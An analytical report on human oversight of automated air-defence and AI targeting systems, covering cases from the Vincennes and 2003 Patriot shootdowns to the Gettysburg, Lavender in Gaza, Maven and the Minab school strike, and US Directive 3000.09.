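The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from one petty officer, whose console must have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out distances and listeners mistook them for altitudes. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

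This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew believed one another over the machine. Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The designers deserve more blame than they received in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, published after parts of the findings leaked, which described the blame as having moved from Aegis to its operators. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height in real time, so he had to read a small display or rely on what people told him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but also recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

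Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the head of Central Command estimated that he had less than a minute to make the decision. The task force commander, on another ship, approved the attack and told him to warn the aircraft first. But that commander had no usable live data link and could not independently check anything the *Vincennes* crew told him.

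The lack of reply to the warnings was also weak evidence that the aircraft was attacking, because a busy airline pilot would have stayed silent too. About half the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres, was probably not listening to the civilian emergency channel.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. His superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an attacker could also use a civilian code, fly in an airline corridor and strike from 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, almost nothing on the crew's screens could have ruled out an attack, and better supervision of the data would not have saved the airliner.

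The tapes also contradicted the Navy's account. Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty contradicted each point. One supervisor clearly remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his closest advisers had selected on their displays, and investigators had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder.

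### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and this crew was watching for Iraqi missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired.

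The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The software had classified the Tornado by its flight path and its lack of an IFF reply, according to the ministry's text, which the aviation forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* reproduces. The crew's own IFF check repeated a test that the software had already applied, so the hostile symbol and the missing IFF reply were not fully independent evidence.

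FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the silence probably came from a power failure that the Tornado's crew could not see. The British board of inquiry also criticised the software's criteria, which engineers had made broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

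FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant only that it was working without its usual communications links to other units. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database adds that the crew was inexperienced. The crew therefore had little experience of the kind of mistake they were supposed to catch, and nobody better informed to ask. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

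On 2 April, another Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in an F/A-18. The Register (2004) discussed the case alongside the Tornado. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the battery's computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew had left automatic firing on but kept the launchers on standby, which prevented the launchers from firing. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired by itself.

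Formally, a person controlled both launches. The crew that fired on the Tornado approved the target without independent evidence about it, and the second crew did not realise that changing the launchers' status would in effect order them to fire. Sterz and colleagues would say that both crews had the power to intervene but lacked knowledge of the situation.

### Hawley on training and vigilance

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot shootdowns for the Army and looked back on them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argues that putting a person at the console does not by itself give humans control of the system. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did little to prepare crews for these errors. It trained them in fixed drills, which teach soldiers to carry out a sequence quickly but not to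 recognise when the computer's answer makes no sense.

Hawley also describes the difficulty of staying alert through a watch that is almost a whole day of boredom and then a minute of panic. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. Hawley wanted more demanding training and more experienced crews, and more than a decade after the shootdowns he was still not satisfied that the Army had provided them.

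Hawley had decades of inside knowledge of the system, but he was generalising from very few accidents. The Tornado case supports his point about expertise better than his point about boredom. The crew was awake and watching, and a more vigilant crew would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a transponder reply. It might have helped them to know that returning aircraft can look like missiles for a few seconds, and that it can be worth waiting.

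### Uruzgan, where nobody was short of time

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone followed three vehicles full of Afghan civilians in Uruzgan province. Its crew flew it remotely from an air base in Nevada, while analysts in Florida watched the same video. No software suggested a target. The crew came to believe the passengers were Taliban fighters manoeuvring against a US special forces team. The team's commander called in helicopters, which destroyed the vehicles. Counts of the dead range from 15 to 23.

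The drone's crew and the analysts had watched the vehicles for more than three hours, about fifty times as long as Rogers had on the *Vincennes*. The analysts reported seeing children, but the crew doubted it, and the ground commander received reports of "adolescents" instead. By the time the helicopters fired, the vehicles were several miles from the American soldiers and driving away.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US command in Afghanistan, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and command posts that had failed to analyse what the video showed. General Stanley McChrystal disciplined six officers. McHale's findings suggest that the crew was inclined to attack from early on. If so, it lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

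This is the strongest case against treating human control as a safeguard in itself. The drone did not choose its own targets, several people could object, and nobody had to decide within seconds. The ground commander still relied on a description that other people had already changed to suggest a threat. A program that recognized and counted children in the video might have helped, but the crew dismissed its own analysts and could have dismissed the software too.

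### The *Gettysburg*

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships, and the carrier's jets were returning to it. The *Gettysburg* mistook two of the jets for missiles and fired at both. Its first missile hit one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. Its second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

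Faulty information on the ship's displays contributed to the mistake this time. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also restricted its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

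The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty. They treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, when the fault was in their own equipment. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's simulator. But investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, and a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on one supposed missile at about the time of the first shot.

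Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a fairly prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Washington Times writes that the second missile deactivated before impact, while Air Force Times reports that the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and the missile explode in the water. Neither account establishes that someone on the ship disabled it, which would have been a successful late intervention.

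The investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training first among the causes and does not mention the IFF faults. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

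Fogarty had called Rogers's decision "prudent" in 1988, partly because he judged it by the information Rogers used, much of which the crew had got wrong. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged the captain by "the totality of information available" to him. By that standard, Rogers's decision would probably have failed too, since the correct height was on a console a few feet away. This matters for any rule that makes a named officer responsible for a weapon, because under Fogarty's standard the officer escapes blame if somebody else made the original mistake.

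### Friendly fire and a missed drone in 2026

There have been several mistaken attacks in the war with Iran, but few findings about them. On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and promised more information once it had investigated. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), the Congressional Research Service has since listed the jets as friendly-fire losses, but the listing does not explain how they happened.

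The type of weapon involved is uncertain. "Air defences" suggests a missile battery like the Patriot, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired. If so, a pilot misidentified the jets, and the incident would show little about the supervision of automated batteries.

The F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December was another friendly-fire loss. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM has not disclosed what the other crew saw or whether their equipment had labelled the F-16 as hostile. The Pentagon had also not released findings on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, by late November.

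The Army has completed a report on the opposite error, a failure to detect a real attack. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and blamed nobody. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026) describes the report as nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot easily test that conclusion.

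Mistaken attacks are connected to failures to stop real ones. Kuwaiti forces shot down the F-15s within about a day of the deaths at Port Shuaiba. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the US frigate *Stark*, whose crew did not fire back. The Navy then made it clearer to its captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the things on Rogers's mind. In signal detection terms, a crew that has just seen the harm from a missed attack will fire on less evidence. This prevents some attacks but makes the crew more likely to shoot at friendly forces or an airliner.

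### Patriot, Aegis and the argument that weak control has become normal

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which does a similar job. They argue that automation bias depends on the organisation as well as on the operator and the machine. In their account, the Army built its Patriot doctrine and training around trusting the automation, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to understand the system's settings and to keep people more closely involved in each engagement.

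The comparison is useful because it identifies things a military can change, but it is weaker as evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The paper appeared in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* fired on its own jets. The deadliest error, by the *Vincennes*, also involved an Aegis ship, with a crew that Fogarty considered adequately trained. The two systems also work in different conditions, since a Patriot battery on land may have to defend an airfield with hundreds of friendly flights a day, while a cruiser can sometimes move away from the traffic. The Navy's habits may well protect against accepting a machine's wrong label, but they did not stop the crew of the *Vincennes* from misidentifying an aircraft themselves.

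Better technology has not eliminated mistaken attacks either. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the *Gettysburg* had far better sensors and networks than the *Vincennes*, and that the jet the *Gettysburg* shot down had been on a predictable refuelling mission.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts study 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns. They argue that militaries have automated air defence step by step for decades, leaving operators with too much to monitor and too little time and insight into the software to do their tasks well. Because the systems stayed in service, they argue, everyday practice made this reduced role count as acceptable human control, without any government having to announce a new standard.

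The Tornado inquiry supports them. The crew approved a target in about a minute by repeating one of the computer's tests, and the British government found that they had followed the rules. The Navy's judgment on the *Gettysburg*'s captain is evidence against them, since the Navy expected him to understand the whole situation and to know that his equipment was faulty. Another possible objection is that speed is unavoidable when a missile is seconds away, and that a slower system would leave more people dead. That is a good reason to fire automatically at missiles, but a weaker one when the target may have people in it.

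### Which failures came from the machine

| Case | What the machine showed | Time to decide | Main human error | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code; probably a stray military code on a separate readout | 3 min 40 s | Reported a descending fighter | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | About 1 min | Accepted the label | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Very short | Made the launchers ready with automatic fire on | 1 |
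| Uruzgan, 2010 | Video without labels | Over 3 hours | Saw civilians as fighters | 15 to 23 |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Not clear from the published accounts | Trusted faulty IFF and ignored other evidence | 0 |

The two Patriot cases are the only ones caused mainly by people trusting a machine's wrong answer. In Uruzgan, the error was entirely human. The error on the *Vincennes* was also mostly human, though a poor display contributed. The crew of the *Gettysburg* trusted equipment that was not working, but they also had better evidence and did not use it.

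The remedies therefore conflict, because an order to question the computer might have saved the Tornado and an order to believe it might have saved the airliner. Giving the person who decides a separate source of information would generally help more. The task force commander in 1988, the Patriot crew and the ground commander in Uruzgan all had the authority to refuse, but each had only the information that had already misled another person or system.

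### The errors that crews prevent

When a crew checks again and holds its fire, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. A few such decisions are on record because they happened close to a disaster. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, two sailors identified the aircraft as an Iranian civilian flight. They said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of its course and its lack of radar emissions. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Rogers himself let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire. The published accounts do not explain what stopped the *Gettysburg*'s launch against the third jet.

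The Patriot's error rate in the 2003 invasion depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements, of which two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same campaign, or about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. The rate per engagement is the better guide to how far one should trust a decision to fire. The rate per flight is closer to the risk for a pilot, though many of those flights never came near a Patriot.

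Neither figure measures how much the crews contributed. The control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 airline flights in one week of July 1988, and American ships shot at none of them. But this may be because the software never proposed those aircraft as targets, not because crews refused to fire. Measuring what people add would require knowing how often the system proposed a friendly or civilian target and a person refused.

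Encounters in which a crew holds fire can still endanger aircraft, and they may go unrecorded. In June 1988, the US frigate *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner. The incident is on record because air traffic controllers in Dubai formally protested. Civil aviation routinely collects confidential reports of such near misses from pilots and controllers. Air defence crews could collect theirs by saving the recording each time someone overrules a hostile label or cancels a launch. A separate team could then check what the target was.

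## People approving targets proposed by software: Gaza and Iran

An air defence crew can check its computer's label against its own radar and sometimes has a few seconds to change its mind, but a planner who approves a target hundreds of kilometres away usually relies on a file that other people compiled. If the weapon has no link to an operator, as is probably true of the simpler LUCAS drone, or will lose its signal on the way, approving the target is the last chance anyone has to control what it hits.

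In Gaza and in the war with Iran, software reportedly proposed or ranked many of the targets that people approved. Most of the published evidence is about bombs and cruise missiles, but a planner approving a drone strike relies on the same kind of target file.

### What a reviewer can see

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users. The software puts information from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile could hit them. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

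| Stage | What the software does | What a person sees | What that person may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Combines video, radar, reports and stored records | A labelled site on a map | When anyone last checked the record |
| Proposal | Marks objects in images and ranks targets | A yellow box, or a place on a list | Evidence the software never received |
| Review | Displays images and files | Whatever there is time to open | Notes in databases that are not connected |
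| Approval | Compares weapons by time, distance and fuel | A target that has passed review | How thorough the review was |
| Strike | Shows live sensor feeds, if there are any | The target area, if a sensor covers it | People who arrive while no sensor is watching |

The last column is partly inference, but officials say an unchecked record and an unconnected database both contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. Commanders who approve targets can refuse any of them, but most of what they know comes from earlier stages, as it did for the ground commander in Uruzgan.

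### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without checking why someone was listed or looking at the raw intelligence.

One officer, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Another officer, identified as B., described a check of "just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams. The officers also said that in about 10 percent of cases the system wrongly marked people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing.

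Checking the target's sex can catch only some of those errors, because a man whom the software has mistaken for a fighter will always pass. Suppose the software lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The officer removes the 20 women and approves the other 980 people, of whom 80 (8.2 percent) are not militants.

The length of the list does not fully explain such short checks. Checking ten thousand names at 20 seconds each would take one person 56 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 833 hours, or about ten days for ten people working eight hours a day. That is little work for an army at war. An officer who expects a suspect to leave a building soon has another reason to hurry.

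The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials. They had reason to hide their names, but outsiders cannot check what each of them did or saw. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so a second newsroom examined the material, but it added no new witnesses. The figure of 20 seconds is one officer's description of their own habit, not an average for the army.

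The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the results are only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The military also told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The claim that people decide is compatible with the officers' account, because someone who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. The two accounts conflict over whether the examination was independent. The army could help settle this by publishing how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

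### Maven on the first day of the war with Iran

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that people have built up over decades. For many of the first day's targets, then, Maven probably ranked sites that people had already proposed, whereas Lavender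 reportedly generated new targets.

Maven lets far fewer people handle the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

A remark by Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, allows a rough test of that. He said that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people doing only analysis would do a third as much. Even automating all the data collection would therefore not fully make up for the smaller staff, although Cukor was speaking loosely and good software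 may also make an hour of analysis more productive.

Maven also identified objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 figures in Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and the error at the school was reportedly not one of object recognition.

### What is established about the Minab strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors air strikes, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor's final count was 156, lower than the 168 Iranian officials first announced.

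The evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the attack. The research group Bellingcat identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of it, and The Intercept (2026) notes that no other country in the war was using Tomahawks. President Trump blamed Iran in March. By June the US government had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but it has not formally accepted responsibility.

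The school had once been part of that military compound. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). These facts do not depend on accounts from anonymous officials.

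In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. The finding concerns their legal duty and does not identify which person or program made the mistake.

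### What officials have said about the cause

Explanations of how the school passed review come mostly from unnamed officials. The best-supported explanation is that the intelligence was outdated. American databases still listed the site as military, which fits both the satellite images and the choice of target. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

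Three sources told CNN that the military, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings included alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry instead emphasised that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven, according to Torpey's summary of what they told Bloomberg. The officials said these staff expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is not clear why. The Minab site was one of the candidates entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

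The last two explanations call for different remedies. A better alert could have helped staff who assumed that a record was sound because no alert appeared, a mistake similar to the errors of omission in Skitka's flight simulator. Staff who saw alerts and dismissed them would probably have dismissed additional alerts too. Both explanations may be correct, for different people or different systems, since the accounts do not establish that the platform with the alerts was Maven.

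In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. They said military lawyers scrutinise the long-standing target lists and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. But the sources were largely describing normal practice, and nobody has shown that reviewers followed it at Minab.

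Their account and Bloomberg's conflict less than the headlines suggest. People let the record go out of date, software reportedly moved it up a list, and people approved the target. Lawfare argues that the military already had the tools to reduce such harm but lacked the institutional commitment to use them. The staff cuts support that view. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

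The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators had sent them to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded their release in July. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Until the report is published, over-reliance on AI is a plausible, well-sourced allegation but not an official finding.

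### The companies' replies

Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying this, but it may also be accurately describing what the Pentagon bought.

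After the strike, Palantir added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically possible, though it might not have caught the Minab record.

Maven also includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision in that strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

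They are probably right, since Maven's users order strikes themselves. But like the Patriot crews in 2003, a person who approves a strike on a school because the file lists it as a naval base can intervene but lacks the knowledge to do so well.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. A summary that left out a record's date could matter a great deal, but there is no public evidence that this happened with the Minab file.

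Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in 2026 the company refused a Pentagon demand to remove that restriction. Such a restriction would not have stopped the Minab strike if a person approved it.

### How many minutes each target could have received

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure would be the review time only if one person, or one group working together, examined every target in turn on the day itself. More generally:

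Minutes per target = reviewers × days × minutes each reviewer works per day / targets

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets or when they began. The table assumes 1,000 targets, one reviewer for each target and 480 minutes of work a day. The first row has as many reviewers as Central Command's civilian-harm team had members after the cuts, the second as many as it had before them, and the third as many as the targeting cell had in the Army's exercises.

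| Reviewers | One day | Two days | Four working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds | 58 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 16 hours |

Reviewers could therefore have had anywhere from half a minute to two full working days for each of the 1,000 strikes. If two people had to check every target separately, each would have had half the time shown.

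An average review time can also hide targets that nobody examined. Officials added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets were new, and ten reviewers spent two eight-hour days on those alone because lawyers had cleared the other 800 targets years earlier. Each new target would get 48 minutes of review, and the average across all 1,000 would still be almost ten minutes. But the reviewers would miss a school that had opened at one of the old targets since the last check.

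After the first day, the pace fell to about 400 targets a day, which would give each of 20 reviewers 24 minutes per target. That is more than twice the one-day figure in the table, but the later reviews were not necessarily better, because forces probably found more of these targets during the fighting and so did not have weeks to study them.

### Why tempo does not prove poor review

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". He may well be right, but the number of strikes does not prove it, because a missile launcher in open desert needs less checking than a building in a town. Airwars found that the first days of the war involved far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign, but cautioned that the number of targets alone does not predict the rate of civilian harm.

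More time on the same stale record would not have helped a reviewer either, just as hours of video did not prevent the mistake at Uruzgan. At Minab, a short check of a different source might have been enough. If looking up a site on a public map takes two minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for five people. Reviewers on classified networks might need longer, and many military sites have no public listing, but the pace of the strikes did not rule out such a check.

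The officials' accounts are better evidence that speed did harm. They told Bloomberg that work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes, and that the demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time for additional confirmation. Neither statement shows how long anyone spent on the Minab file.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Someone did check after Minab, and an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. That evidence could have prompted Central Command to look for other old records among its remaining targets before the next strikes. American and Israeli forces hit about 12,000 more targets over the following month, and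 the published accounts do not establish whether anyone made that search.

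## National rules on human judgement over weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), governs what the armed forces may build and put into service, how they test it, and how they train the people who use it. Every weapon it covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the policy sets no minimum time for checking a target. Some weapons also need approval from very senior officials.

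The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that news reports have often claimed that it does.

### Senior review

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs the approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

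| What they verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, procedures and training allow for it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone is monitoring for changed conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action |
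| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

Formal development starts only after engineers have settled on a preliminary design. Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover earlier research. Fielding, however, includes any operational use, even of a prototype. A navy laboratory could therefore let an experimental boat choose its own targets in an exercise without senior review, but would need approval before sending the same boat on a wartime patrol.

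An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials reviewed. The directive does not define "substantially", so a navy that updates its recognition software every month would have to judge each time whether the change was substantial.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. By January 2023, officials were declining to discuss specific weapons with campaigners. The Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. There is no public example of the reviewers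 rejecting a weapon or sending it back for changes.

### Exemptions, waivers and reports to Congress

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review if their makers do not intend them to act autonomously in any mode. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

The other two exemptions are for defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The first covers the defence of bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot are examples. The second covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. Both allow only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.

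The Pentagon widened these exemptions in 2023 by adding the one for uncrewed vehicles and extending the one for bases to networked weapons located away from the base they protect. According to Breaking Defense, the supervisor no longer has to be near the weapon, which may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site is watching. That could stop a missile attack that begins with jamming, but it could also lead to mistaken launches like the Patriot ones in 2003, with no crew present to notice.

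Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. In his example, a robot carrying supplies wanders near enemy tanks and fires at them to defend itself. The tanks count as materiel, although they have crews inside.

An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and its operators need training. Officials must also document why it is exempt before development and again before fielding.

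Any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

The U.S. Congress has added three reporting duties since 2023. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* sets the third duty, which is to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

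Congress may not hear about a waiver for thirty days. American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran, so a waiver issued on the first day could have covered all of those strikes before Congress was notified. Exempt weapons need no waiver, so using them does not trigger this notice.

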